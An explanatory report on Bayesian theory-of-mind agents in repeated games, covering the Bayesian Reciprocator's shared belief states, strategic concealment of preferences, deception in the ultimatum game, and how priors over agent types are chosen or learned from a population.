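Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid choosing a depth for the chain of beliefs about beliefs. In the Give-Keep game, the chain ends at the first move, when both players still have their priors. Bob can therefore start there and work forwards, interpreting each action using the beliefs that earlier actions produced.

If Alice and Bob have the same prior and see the same actions, an outsider who also saw those actions could calculate one set of probabilities about both players. That set gives Alice's belief about Bob, Bob's belief about what Alice believes, and so on indefinitely. Unlike the outsider, Alice knows her own type, but this doesn't change what she infers about Bob, because he chose his actions without knowing it.

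With more than two players, some may miss events that others see. The Bayesian Reciprocator therefore keeps a separate belief state for each set of players who have observed something together. When someone acts, it updates them as follows:

1. Find the sets whose members all saw the action.
2. For each of these sets, use its current beliefs to work out what the actor would have intended under each possible type.
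3. Convert the intentions into likelihoods, allowing for slips, and apply Bayes' rule to that set's beliefs about the actor.
4. Leave every other set's beliefs as they were.

Suppose Alice refuses to give to Bob in private, and later Bob refuses to give to Alice in front of Carol. In the state that Alice and Bob share, Alice already looks selfish, so a Reciprocator would have refused her, and Bob has a 0.66 probability of being a Reciprocator and 0.33 of being Selfish. The state that Carol shares with them doesn't include the first refusal, so she assumes that a Reciprocator would have given and assigns a probability of 0.86 to Bob being Selfish. The formula has Carol reason as if Bob knew only what they had both seen, so she doesn't allow for events she didn't see.

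The computational resources the method needs depend on which players see which interactions. If every interaction is private, the number of belief states grows linearly with the number of players, because a Reciprocator needs one for each partner. If everyone sees everything, one shared state is enough, and its size grows linearly because it has to describe every player. If visibility varies freely, a Reciprocator might need a state for every possible combination of observers. With N players there are up to 2ᴺ combinations, or 1,024 for 10 players and more than a million for 20.

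The researchers' simulations stay well below that limit. Each interaction in their evolutionary runs involves two or three players, and either those players alone see it or everyone does. With 10 players, there are 166 possible sets of observers (45 pairs, 120 trios and the whole group). Simulating a society with overlapping circles of gossip would take more computation.

A shared belief state also requires a shared prior. If Alice is a Reciprocator whose prior is 0.3, she will keep on her first move out of caution. If Bob assumes her prior is 0.5 like his, he will conclude she is probably Selfish. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues give every Reciprocator the same prior, so this mistake cannot happen in their simulations. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* argues that AI agents deployed by different principals cannot be expected to have the same priors, or to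 know one another's, unless someone coordinates them.

### When players wrongly think they saw the same thing

The method can also fail if Alice misperceives an action. Suppose both players are Reciprocators, and Bob gives but Alice sees him keep. Each thinks the other saw the same thing.

| Event | Alice's version of the shared beliefs | Bob's version of the shared beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Bob gives, but Alice sees "keep" | Bob is probably Selfish (0.86) | Bob is probably a Reciprocator (0.66) |
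| Alice keeps | Alice is probably a Reciprocator (0.66), since her refusal was justified | Alice is probably Selfish (0.86), since she refused a cooperator |
| Bob keeps | Bob is almost certainly Selfish (0.99) | Bob is probably still a Reciprocator, since his refusal was justified |

After one misperception and two sensible replies, each player considers the other selfish and expects the other to know why. After Bob's slip, the players lost a few points before cooperation resumed, because both had seen the same "keep" and could agree about what Alice's reply meant. Now they are interpreting the same replies against different histories, and neither has a hypothesis that would let them detect the mistake. To recover, Bob would have to consider that Alice might have seen something else, so he would again need separate beliefs about what she believes. This is why observation errors do more damage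 than slips in the simulations of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues.

### Hiding a preference

The agents so far have chosen actions for their immediate results. If Alice knows that Bob will draw conclusions from her actions, she can also choose an action for what it will lead him to conclude.

*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) studies this in a game between a buyer and a seller. An apple and an orange lie at opposite ends of a corridor. The buyer walks to one of them and eats it, gaining its value minus the distance walked. The seller, who knows the distances but not the values, sees this choice and sets prices for another apple and another orange. The buyer must then buy one of them. The two values add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices. The seller starts with a uniform prior over the buyer's values.

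A naive buyer ignores the seller and usually walks to whichever fruit gives the better immediate result. Because the two fruits' values sum to 10, and so do their distances, the better choice is the apple if its value is greater than its distance. A seller who assumes the buyer is naive and sees them walk 8 steps for an apple infers that the apple is worth at least 8 to them and charges just under 8.

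The next buyer up the hierarchy simulates this seller before choosing. To see what the buyer can gain, suppose that no choices are random, and that the apple is worth 1 to the buyer and is 2 steps away, while the orange is worth 9 and is 8 steps away.

| First choice | Immediate result | Seller's inference | Price of the orange afterwards | Buyer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 9 − 8 = 1 | The orange is worth at least 8 | 8 | 1 + (9 − 8) = 2 |
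| Apple | 1 − 2 = −1 | The orange is worth at most 8 | 4.50 | −1 + (9 − 4.50) = 3.50 |

The buyer takes a fruit it hardly likes to get the other one cheaply. In Alon and colleagues' simulations, this buyer always picked an apple that was within about 2 steps, whatever it was worth. When the apple was 7 steps away, the buyer was more likely to choose it than the orange only if the apple's value exceeded about 7.5, whereas a naive buyer would switch at 7. Planning ahead considerably reduced how much a choice revealed about the buyer's values (measured as mutual information), particularly when one fruit was close. The simulations did not reward the buyer for secrecy, so it hid its preferences only because doing so lowered the price.

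A more sophisticated seller expects the bluff. It infers nothing when the buyer takes a nearby fruit, so it prices both fruits equally, but it treats a long walk to a fruit as strong evidence of a real preference. An even more sophisticated buyer has little to gain against this sceptical seller and behaves much like the previous buyer.

By picking up an apple, the buyer misleads an observer trying to infer its utility function, much as a lie would. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* defines lying as saying something one believes to be false so that someone else will believe it. The buyer says nothing, so it isn't lying in this usual sense. But an observer who infers its preference from its action, as would be correct for a naive buyer, will be wrong if the buyer anticipates that inference.

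Alon and colleagues emphasise that concealment requires a conflict of interest as well as theory of mind. If the seller wanted to stock the buyer's favourite fruit, the buyer would have good reason to reveal it. Devaine and colleagues' results fit this claim, since less sophisticated learners were fooled by more sophisticated ones in hide-and-seek but generally predicted them well in the battle of the sexes.

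### Too little suspicion and too much

Repeated interaction gives a deceiver more time to profit from a false belief. In *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024), simulated agents play 12 rounds of the ultimatum game. A sender proposes how to split 1 unit of money, and neither player gets anything if the receiver refuses. The simplest senders either make random offers or start at nothing and raise their offer after each refusal, up to a limit. A receiver who identifies the second kind should refuse until the offers improve. Refusing a random sender achieves nothing, so the receiver should accept anything above its own minimum.

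A deeper sender exploits this by posing as random. It opens with an offer between 0.1 and 0.4, which the receiver would not expect from a sender that starts by offering nothing, and then makes the lowest offers that the receiver will accept. The receiver keeps believing that the sender is random, because a random sender is as likely to produce a run of low offers as any other sequence. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, point out that such a receiver might still notice that something is wrong, even though it cannot work out what the sender is doing.

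A receiver two levels up recognises the trick and can bluff in return, by refusing low offers as if its own minimum were higher. But it does badly against simple senders. It needs about 5 rounds to identify a sender that really is random, while the shallower receiver needs 2. If a sender starts low but would raise its offers when refused, the receiver mistakes the low offers for random ones and accepts most of them. Because it rarely refuses, it never sees the evidence that would correct this mistake.

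This failure comes partly from how the researchers built the hierarchy. Apart from the random sender, their receiver considers only senders exactly one level below it, whereas Devaine and colleagues' learners consider every lower level and infer which one they are facing. A receiver that also considered the simpler senders might have recognised them, but it would have had more hypotheses to track.

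### Whether a cooperative signal can be faked

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compare their agent, the Reciprocator, with cooperators that recognise each other by a visible tag, which a cheat could copy. The Reciprocator's signal is its behaviour, which they claim "cannot be faked or imitated without adopting it".

This is partly right. An Alice who wants to look like a Reciprocator in every situation has to give whenever a real one would, so Bob benefits just as much. But the example of the buyer with the apple shows that an agent can produce the belief it wants without imitating every action.

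Suppose Alice is selfish but plans ahead and knows how Bob updates. They play a version of the Give-Keep game in which the stakes alternate. In one round, a gift lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. In the next, the amounts are 10 and 30. Alice moves first in each round, giving when the stakes are low and keeping when they are high.

Under the slip model, Alice's "give" multiplies Bob's odds of Reciprocator against Selfish by 19, and her "keep" divides them by 19. His belief that she is a Reciprocator alternates between 0.5 and 0.66. Because it stays above the threshold of 1/3, he gives every time unless someone slips. Over each pair of rounds, Alice gains 32 points and Bob loses 8. If both had always given, each would have gained 22.

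Alice keeps half the time and gives half the time, which would be very unlikely for either a Reciprocator or a Selfish player with a 5% error rate. Bob can't detect this with Bayes' rule alone, because it compares only the types on his list. The slip model also gives all refusals the same weight, so Alice can offset a high-stakes refusal with a low-stakes gift. Softmax makes this much harder. With a precision of 1, Bob's belief that she is a Reciprocator would drop below 0.02 after her first high-stakes refusal, because a Reciprocator would be very unlikely to make a mistake that loses so much utility.

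The tournaments in the 2025 paper contain no player like this Alice. Players with utility functions maximise their utility in the current game only, so none of them gives now in order to be trusted later. The prisoner's dilemma tournaments do include an extortion strategy, a fixed rule designed to gain more than its opponent, and the Reciprocator outcompetes it under most of the conditions tested. This is evidence that the Reciprocator resists cheats that follow simple rules, but it doesn't support the broader claim, because none of those cheats chooses its actions by predicting what the Reciprocator will believe.

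## Setting the prior over agent types

Every calculation so far has started from a prior that somebody chose. In repeated games, that choice can affect how much an agent earns in the long run, even if the agent correctly identifies its partner by the fifth round. Bob's prior may therefore still matter after he has revised it.

### Equal shares, known frequencies and favouritism

Researchers commonly give every type on the list the same probability, so the result depends on which types the designer included. With Selfish, Altruistic and Bayesian Reciprocator, each type gets 1/3. That is the threshold at which Bob gives in the Give-Keep game, so he would choose at random. If the designer adds a Spiteful type, each share falls to 1/4 and Bob keeps, although nothing about Alice has changed. In the prisoner's dilemma tournaments of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, the Reciprocator competes with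 seven fixed rules, so a uniform prior would give its own type only 1/8.

A designer who knows how common each type is can match the prior to the true population. In the simulation with four Reciprocators, three Selfish players and three Altruistic ones, a Reciprocator's matched prior is again 1/3 for each type. In theory, no other prior will earn Bob more on average if his partners come at random from a known population and he plans far enough ahead. But designers rarely know how common each type is, and in an evolutionary simulation the frequencies change from one generation to the next. The designer then has to guess, unless the agents estimate the frequencies from earlier partners.

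The prior of 0.5 on the Reciprocator's own type deliberately departs from both approaches, since its purpose is to get cooperation started. A designer can go further and calculate the prior from the payoffs it is likely to produce. *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs over Policy Types* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) tested eight such priors against a uniform one.

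### Planning against a list of types

Their agent runs Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA), an algorithm that Albrecht and Ramamoorthy introduced in 2013. The types on its list are complete behavioural rules. In each round, HBA does the following:

1. Use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each type.
2. For each action it could take, predict how each type would act now and in later rounds, updating the probabilities again along every imagined path.
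3. Weight the payoffs on each path by how likely the path is, and choose the action with the highest expected total. If several actions tie, pick one at random.

Writing a for HBA's action, b for the other player's and u for HBA's payoff, the expected value of an action is:

E(a) = Σ P(type | history) × P(b | history, type) × [u(a, b) + best E in the next round]

The sum is over every type and every action b. "Harsanyi" in the name refers to the types, and "Bellman" to Richard Bellman's equation, which defines an action's value as its immediate payoff plus the best payoff that can follow. Unlike the Bayesian Reciprocator, HBA counts only its own payoff, but it includes payoffs from later rounds.

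Albrecht and colleagues point out that HBA needs no separate instruction to explore. The paths it considers include what it would learn from each action, so it can calculate whether a probe is worthwhile, as Bob did when he considered defecting to see how Alice would react. Albrecht and colleagues also prove that HBA's predictions eventually become correct if the true type is on the list and never changes.

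The planning takes a lot of computation. Two players with two actions each can produce four combinations per round, so there are 1,024 possible paths over five rounds and more than a million over ten. In practice HBA has to stop at some depth, and this limit matters for the effect of the prior.

### Ten priors in 78 games

The experiment used 78 repeated games, each with two players who choose between two actions. In each game, each player ranks the four possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), without ties, and the ranks serve as payoffs. The set includes every distinct game of this form, counting relabelled versions as the same game. The players agree on the best outcome in 21 of the games and disagree in the other 57.

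HBA always had ten types on its list: the true one and nine decoys generated at random. The researchers ran the whole experiment with three families of types:

- Leaders, followers and triggers aim for a particular sequence of joint actions. If the other player deviates, a leader punishes it, a follower carries on from a random point in the sequence, and a trigger switches permanently to a defensive strategy.
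- Decision trees, bred by an evolutionary algorithm, choose an action from the other player's last three actions and never randomise.
- Small neural networks, bred in a similar way, look at both players' last two actions and can randomise.

HBA also faced three kinds of opponent. One was a type drawn at random from the same family as the decoys and played for 100 rounds. The other two learned from HBA's behaviour and played for 10,000 rounds. A "fictitious player" counts how often HBA has taken each action and chooses its best response to those frequencies. A "conditioned fictitious player" keeps a separate count for each combination of actions in the previous round. For these two opponents, the researchers excluded games in which one action was always better for the opponent, leaving 48 games. They ran every game ten times against each opponent.

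The ten priors were:

| Prior | How it distributes probability |
|---|---|
| Uniform | Equally over all ten types |
| Random | 0.0001 to each of five types picked at random, the rest equally over the other five |
| Utility | More to types against which HBA can earn more |
| Stackelberg | More to types that earn more themselves when HBA plays its best against them |
| Welfare | More to types with a higher sum of the two players' payoffs |
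| Fairness | More to types with a higher product of the two players' payoffs |
| Four linear-program priors | So as to limit the loss from planning against the wrong type, with one version for each of the four goals above |

The Utility, Stackelberg, Welfare and Fairness priors all set P(type) ∝ V(type)¹⁰, where V is the relevant payoff over the first five rounds if HBA plays optimally against that type. The exponent of 10 magnifies small differences between types.

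The prisoner's dilemma, one of the 78 games, shows how different these priors can be. Its payoffs are ranks. A player gets 4 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection and 1 for cooperating against a defector. Suppose Bob's list holds only two types of Alice. One always cooperates, and the other, the unforgiving type, cooperates until Bob defects and then defects forever. Over five rounds, Bob's best plan against the first type is to defect every time, which earns him 20 points and Alice 5. His best plan against the unforgiving type is to cooperate four times and defect in the last round, which earns him 16 points and Alice 13.

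| Prior | Probability that Alice always cooperates | Bob's first move if he plans at least two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.50 | Either, since the two are tied |
| Utility | 0.90 | Defect |
| Stackelberg | 0.0001 | Cooperate |
| Welfare | 0.18 | Cooperate |
| Fairness | 0.0007 | Cooperate |

The linear-program priors start from a table of how much worse HBA does when it plans against one type but the other player is actually a different type. The program then finds the probabilities that minimize the worst-case expected loss. In this example, Bob loses 4 points over five rounds if he treats an unconditional cooperator as unforgiving, and the same if he makes the opposite mistake. The Utility version of the program therefore assigns 0.5 to each type, which gives an expected loss of 2 whichever type the other player is. The program assumes that HBA picks one type at random and plans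 only against that type. HBA actually plans against all of them at once, so the calculated limit on the loss may be wrong.

In the full experiment, the Utility prior consistently led to higher payoffs for HBA than the uniform prior. The Stackelberg prior consistently led to higher payoffs for the other player and to higher welfare and fairness. The Welfare and Fairness priors had similar effects to the Stackelberg prior, though less consistently, and the linear-program versions followed much the same pattern. The random prior also concentrated its probability on a few types but didn't consistently do better or worse than the uniform prior, so the effects came from which types a prior favoured, not merely from how unevenly it spread probability.

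These results are good evidence of the direction of the effects, because they held across all three families of types and all three opponents. They are weaker evidence of the size, because the comparison between priors counts how often a prior did significantly better than the uniform prior, not by how much.

### Why early moves have lasting effects

Albrecht and colleagues found that HBA often identified the true type within 3 to 5 rounds, and in most cases within 20. The prior still affected the average payoff, even in games that lasted 10,000 rounds, because the first few moves had already changed how the other player behaved.

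In the prisoner's dilemma example, a Bob with the Utility prior defects immediately. If Alice is unforgiving, her next move makes him certain of it, but by then she will never cooperate again. He then gets 2 points per round, whereas a Bob with the Welfare prior gets 3. The Welfare Bob never learns which type Alice is, because both types cooperate with him, so in this case the agent with the more accurate posterior earns less. If Alice always cooperates, the Utility Bob gets 4 per round and the Welfare Bob still gets 3.

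Planning further ahead can make the prior matter more. Alice's possible types differ only in how they respond to a defection, which affects Bob in later rounds. If Bob considers only the current round, he defects whatever his prior, because defecting always gives a higher payoff in a single round. If he considers two or more rounds, he defects when his prior probability that Alice always cooperates is above 1/2 and cooperates when it is below.

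In other games, deeper planning removes the effect of the prior. Suppose Alice copies Bob's previous move, and he doesn't know how she will open. His payoffs are:

| | Alice plays A | Alice plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Bob plays A | 4 | 1 |
| Bob plays B | 2 | 3 |

If Bob plans two rounds at a time, he opens with A when he thinks the probability that she will open with A is above 1/4. Suppose she opens with B. With a prior of 0.3, Bob plays A and gets 1 point, then gets 4 in every later round because she copies him. With a prior of 0.2, he plays B and gets 3. He now knows which type she is, but he never switches to A, because switching would earn him 1 + 4 = 5 points over the next two rounds and staying with B earns 3 + 3 = 6. If he planned four rounds ahead, switching would earn 13 points instead of 12, so he would end up getting 4 points per round with either prior.

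Early moves also matter because some opponents learn. A fictitious player chooses its moves based on HBA's past moves, and HBA chooses its own based on what it predicts the fictitious player will do next. Two priors that lead to different opening moves can therefore produce different courses of play, even after HBA has identified how its opponent learns. A planner that looked far enough ahead would find that it could steer the opponent back, at some initial loss.

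Albrecht and colleagues compare the success of their priors to "optimism", the machine learning principle of treating uncertain options as good until experience shows otherwise. With the Utility prior, HBA opens as if its partner were profitable. If that is true, the opening leads to high payoffs. Otherwise, HBA soon learns this and adjusts, although the example of the unforgiving Alice shows that it can adjust too late. Across the 78 games, such losses were evidently too small or too rare to cancel the gains.

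In the trials with randomly generated opponents, the uniform prior was accurate. The researchers generated the true type in the same way as the decoys, so each type on the list was equally likely to be the real one. A planner without limits could not have done better on average with any other prior. The Utility prior's advantage in these trials therefore probably comes from making up for short-sighted planning, as a prior of 0.3 did in the copying game.

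### A prior that favours one's own type

The Bayesian Reciprocator is even more short-sighted than HBA because it considers only the current game. In *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence*, Kleiman-Weiner (2018) gave an earlier version of the agent the same prior of 0.5 on its own type. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues report that the results of their 2025 paper are robust to the exact value of this prior, but they put the details in a supplementary figure and do not state in the main text which values they tried.

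A low enough prior on Reciprocators would stop them from ever cooperating with each other in a fixed game. The following calculation uses the published equations but does not appear in the paper. In it, two Reciprocators play the Give-Keep game, and slips are rare. Each assigns a prior of p to the other being a Reciprocator and splits the rest equally between Selfish and Altruistic.

If p is above 1/3, Bob gives on the first move. If it is below, he keeps, and Alice has to interpret this. She knows that a Reciprocator with his prior would have kept, and so would a Selfish player, but an Altruist would have given. One "keep" therefore all but rules out Altruistic, and her belief that Bob is a Reciprocator rises to:

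p ÷ [p + (1 − p)/2] = 2p/(1 + p)

This is above 1/3 if p is above 1/5, so when p is between 1/5 and 1/3, Bob's refusal makes Alice willing to give. Her gift makes Bob almost certain that she isn't Selfish, which raises his belief to 2p/(1 + p) as well, and he gives too.

If p is below 1/5, Alice keeps as well. From then on, a Reciprocator and a Selfish player would both intend to keep in every round, so no amount of further play changes the odds between them. Here are three examples, with 5% slips:

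| Prior on Reciprocator | Bob's first move | Alice's belief that he is a Reciprocator | Her reply | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | give | 0.66 | give | Both give |
| 0.30 | keep | 0.45 | give | Both give from then on |
| 0.15 | keep | 0.25 | keep | Both keep indefinitely |

In the last case each player gives up 2 points for every pair of turns, although each is the kind of partner the other would like to help. An accidental gift doesn't get them cooperating. A Reciprocator and a Selfish player would both have meant to keep, so the gift is equally unlikely from either, and Alice takes it as evidence that Bob may be an Altruist. Her belief that he is a Reciprocator falls back to 0.15.

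A longer list of types can cause the same problem. Under a uniform prior, once Alice rules out the types that give, her belief that she faces a Reciprocator is 1 divided by the number of types that remain. If three types besides the Reciprocator always keep, that belief is 1/4 and the pair never cooperates.

The thresholds also depend on r, the giver's loss from a gift divided by the other player's gain. Bob gives at once when p is above r, and cooperation can start after a refusal when p is above r/(2 − r).

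| What a gift costing 1 brings | Gives at once if p is above | Cooperation starts after a refusal if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

So a prior of 0.5 leaves a comfortable margin when gifts triple in value, but none when their value is multiplied by only 1.5. At lower returns, two Reciprocators with this prior would also keep indefinitely instead of giving in a fixed game with these three types.

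### How varied games break the trap

The trap can occur only in a game where Reciprocators and Selfish players always intend the same thing. Most of the simulations by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues draw new costs and benefits for each interaction, and in some of the resulting games the two types intend different things even when trust is low.

The clearest case is a gift that costs nothing. The researchers draw each cost from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, so about 37% of costs are zero. A Reciprocator with any belief above zero strictly prefers to make a free gift because it places some value on the other player's gain. A Selfish player is indifferent and chooses at random.

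Suppose Bob and Alice start with a prior of 0.15, and Bob has refused to give in the standard game. The refusal is evidence against Altruistic, so Alice's belief that he is a Reciprocator is 0.25. Bob then gives her something for free. A Reciprocator would have done this with probability 0.95 and a Selfish player with probability 0.5, so the gift is evidence against Selfish and raises her belief to 0.38. That is enough for her to give in the standard game.

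Gifts with a high return also help. A Reciprocator with a belief of 0.25 will give up 1 if the other player gains more than 4. In these simulations, when a player gives up 1, the receiver gains 1 plus an amount drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 5. This total exceeds 4 about 55% of the time. A Selfish player would make such a gift only by mistake, so a single one would raise Alice's belief from 0.25 to about 0.77.

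Varied games therefore plausibly explain why the reported results are robust to the prior. A lower prior mainly delays cooperation until an opportunity arises that requires a small enough sacrifice. This delay could still hurt players who interact only a few times. A fixed prisoner's dilemma offers no such opportunities, so robustness in one setting may not carry over to the other.

Another way out is a choice model in which agents are less likely to make mistakes that lose them more utility. In the thesis version, agents choose by softmax with a precision of 5. In the Give-Keep game, a Reciprocator with a belief of 0.25 would then give about 22% of the time, because giving is only slightly worse for it than keeping. A Selfish player would give about 1% of the time. One gift would raise the receiver's belief to about 0.9, so the pair would probably escape eventually.

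A visible sign of a player's type could also raise the prior directly, which Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest as a way to speed up cooperation. They argue that a false signal would do little damage because a few defections would expose the cheat. Under the equations, this is true for moderate priors. If Alice is Selfish but looks so trustworthy that Bob's prior is 0.9, one refusal lowers his belief to 0.47 and a second lowers it to 0.05. He stops giving after two refusals, instead of after one with the usual prior of 0.5.

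### Whether it is still a belief

A prior that a designer chooses for its effect on payoffs still works like a belief inside the algorithm. Bayes' rule updates it, and enough evidence that distinguishes the types will override it. But Albrecht and colleagues separate their priors from the "uninformed" priors that statisticians use to express complete uncertainty. Their priors are meant to maximise payoffs, so they also depend on factors unrelated to the partner's type.

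In the prisoner's dilemma, the Utility prior gave a probability of 0.90 that Alice always cooperates. Adding 10 points to every payoff would lower this to 0.64, because the two types' totals would be closer in proportion. But neither player would have any reason to act differently, and Bob would have learned nothing about Alice, so his estimate of her type should not depend on where he sets the zero of his payoff scale.

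Bob's prior probability of 0.5 for Reciprocators is also inaccurate as a forecast in many populations. In the population where a third of the other players are Reciprocators, he expects a stranger who moves first to give with probability 0.725, but the true probability is 0.65. The error is larger for types than for actions. After seeing one gift, Bob is 66% sure that the stranger is a Reciprocator, while an observer whose prior matched the population would be 49% sure. More evidence usually shrinks this gap, but not if Bob sees only situations in which Reciprocators and Altruists behave alike.

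The 0.5 can be read more charitably as a decision about how to treat strangers. The Reciprocator's belief about another agent is also the weight it gives that agent's welfare, so starting at 0.5 means counting a stranger's gain half as much as its own until the stranger's behaviour suggests otherwise. Such a decision can't be true or false, but the agent also uses the same number to interpret what the stranger does, and the number can be wrong for that purpose.

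An agent that looked further ahead could make the same generous opening with an accurate belief about its partners. Suppose Bob's partners are all either Reciprocators, who will return his gifts, or Selfish players. Each pair plays 10 rounds with one turn each per round, and nobody makes mistakes. Compared with never giving, opening with a gift gains Bob 20 points with a Reciprocator and loses him 1 with a Selfish partner, so it raises his average score if more than 1 partner in 21 is a Reciprocator. If Bob plans ahead, he could correctly believe that only 10% of strangers are Reciprocators and still give. If he considers only the current game, he has to overestimate that share to make the same move.

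Natural selection may produce such biases too. In *Evolution of a Theory of Mind*, Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024) simulated players who reason about each other in the centipede game, where two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or continue in the hope of higher gains. Strategies with limited reasoning flourished as long as players sometimes made reasoning mistakes and the future gains were tempting enough, and an optimism bias evolved alongside the error-prone reasoning. Because selection rewards payoffs rather than accuracy, this suggests that an optimistic prior can be useful, but it isn't evidence that the prior is true.

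A designer who wants both accurate estimates and generous openings can give the agent a realistic prior and let it plan further ahead. This requires much more computation, so adjusting the prior is often more practical. The agent's probabilities then serve partly to steer its behaviour, so estimating what its partners are really like requires recalculating the posterior from a prior that matches the population.

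## Learning the prior from a population of agents

A designer who doesn't know what strangers are like can let the agent learn this from the partners it meets. Each partner gives Bob some evidence about the population they came from. If six of his last eight partners were Selfish, he should think the ninth is more likely to be Selfish too, even though he has never seen her act.

Learning the prior from a population is a different task from inferring one partner's type. For example, when Albarracin and colleagues' agents faced a partner with little concern for others, their estimate of that partner's tendency to cooperate settled at a negative value and became more certain over time. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' Reciprocator also learns about each partner, but it starts with the same prior of 0.5 for every stranger, no matter how many Selfish players it has already met.

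### Counting types

In a hierarchical model, Bob is uncertain about each partner's type and also about how common each type is. He represents the frequencies as three numbers that add up to 1, θ(R), θ(A) and θ(S), for Reciprocator, Altruistic and Selfish. His beliefs about these numbers usually take the form of a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive "count" for each type:

P(θ) ∝ θ(R)^(a − 1) × θ(A)^(b − 1) × θ(S)^(c − 1)

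Bob's prior probability that the next partner is a Reciprocator equals the average of θ(R) under this distribution, a ÷ (a + b + c). Whenever he learns a partner's type, he adds 1 to that type's count. Starting counts of 2, 1 and 1 reproduce the prior that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use.

| | Reciprocator | Altruistic | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting counts | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Prior for the first partner | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
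| Types of the first eight partners | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| New counts | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Prior for the ninth partner | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.58 |

In the Give-Keep game, Bob now scores giving to a stranger at 3 × 0.25 − 1 = −0.25, so he no longer gives first.

The starting counts, which the designer chooses, act as imaginary partners Bob met before the simulation, so a larger total makes his prior change more slowly with experience. Counts of 20, 10 and 10 also give him a starting prior of 0.5 on Reciprocator, but after the same eight partners it would be 21/48, or 0.44, and he would still give.

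If the population changes, as it does in evolutionary simulations, old partners become a poor guide to new ones. Bob can allow for this by multiplying all his counts by 0.9 before adding each new partner. The total count levels off at 10, so his prior mainly reflects his recent partners.

### When a partner's type remains uncertain

Bob rarely learns a partner's type for certain. After one gift from Alice, he thinks there is a 66% chance that she is a Reciprocator, a 33% chance that she is Altruistic and a 2% chance that she is Selfish. He can add these probabilities to his counts as fractions instead of choosing one type. The starting counts of 2, 1 and 1 become 2.66, 1.33 and 1.02, which gives a prior of 0.53, 0.27 and 0.20 for the next partner.

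For a single partner, these fractions are exactly the right average over the cases where Bob should have added 1 to the Reciprocator count (probability 0.66), to the Altruistic count (probability 0.33), and so on. Over many partners, they are only an approximation, because what Bob learns from later partners can change the probabilities he should assign to earlier partners' types. If he finds that the population contains many Altruists, he should go back and reinterpret Alice's gift.

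Fractions protect Bob from mistaking his own assumptions for evidence. Suppose that eight strangers each give to him once and then leave.

| Method | Reciprocator | Altruistic | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 1 to the most likely type | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Adding fractions | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Both types would have given, so the eight gifts are no evidence that Reciprocators are more common than Altruists. Fractional counts keep the ratio between them at the 2 to 1 the designer chose, while whole counts raise it to 10 to 1. Bob cannot learn which of the two types is more common, or by how much, if he never sees them behave differently.

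Bob should add a partner's type probabilities to his counts only once, when he has finished with that partner. If he added them after every action, someone who acted 20 times would count as 20 people. *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2019) does update a Dirichlet prior after every action, but its agent faces a single opponent. The agent adds 1 to the count of whichever model of that opponent produced the latest move, so the counts describe that opponent and need not match the frequencies of types in a population.

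### How pessimism can spread

An agent that learns its prior can be unlucky in its early partners. If half of all strangers are Reciprocators, as Bob's starting counts imply, about 1 agent in 28 will still meet at most one among its first eight partners. Even if that agent identifies all eight correctly, its prior falls to 0.25 or less and it stops giving first.

If this happens to Bob, he gets stuck just as he would with a low fixed prior. Reciprocators and Selfish partners both keep, so he can't tell them apart. His counts for the two types then grow in their existing ratio of 3 to 7, so his prior on Reciprocator can never rise above 0.3, too low for him to give first.

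His caution also affects others. Carol is a new Reciprocator with counts of 2, 1 and 1, and she assumes that strangers share her prior. When a pessimistic Reciprocator keeps on its first move, she becomes 86% sure that it is Selfish and adds that to her counts. Her prior on Reciprocator falls to 0.42 after one such meeting, 0.36 after two and 0.31 after three. She then stops giving first as well, although all three strangers were Reciprocators too.

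If payoffs determine which types reproduce, the forecast can come true. Reciprocators that withhold help from one another earn no more than Selfish players, so they lose the advantage that would have made them more common.

A designer can reduce the danger with larger starting counts, or by having Bob occasionally give to a stranger he distrusts. One gift loses him a point, but the reply helps him tell a Reciprocator from a Selfish player. Bob can also learn by watching other pairs. When everyone could see every interaction, the agents of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues distinguished Altruists from Reciprocators faster than in private games, because they saw Altruists helping players known to be Selfish.

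Shared observation would also prevent Carol's mistake, because agents that learned from the same public record could keep their priors the same.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) leave learning the prior to future work, but they suggest that an agent could learn it from several partners or inherit it culturally from earlier generations. They also suggest that agents could discover which types exist, as well as how common each one is.

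### Making room for new types

An ordinary Dirichlet prior divides all the probability among the listed types, while a Dirichlet process, its "nonparametric" extension, always leaves some for types that have not appeared yet. After n partners, the probability that the next one belongs to a type already seen k times is k ÷ (n + α), and the probability of a new type is α ÷ (n + α). A larger α makes new types more probable. With α = 1, Bob would assign a new type probability 1/9 after eight partners and 1/100 after 99.

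To use Bayes' rule, Bob also needs to know how a type he has never seen might behave. He can average over possibilities, for example by assuming that a new type gives at a fixed rate that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If a partner's behavior fits none of the old types, Bob raises his probability that the partner is a new type and uses the partner's actions to narrow down its rate.

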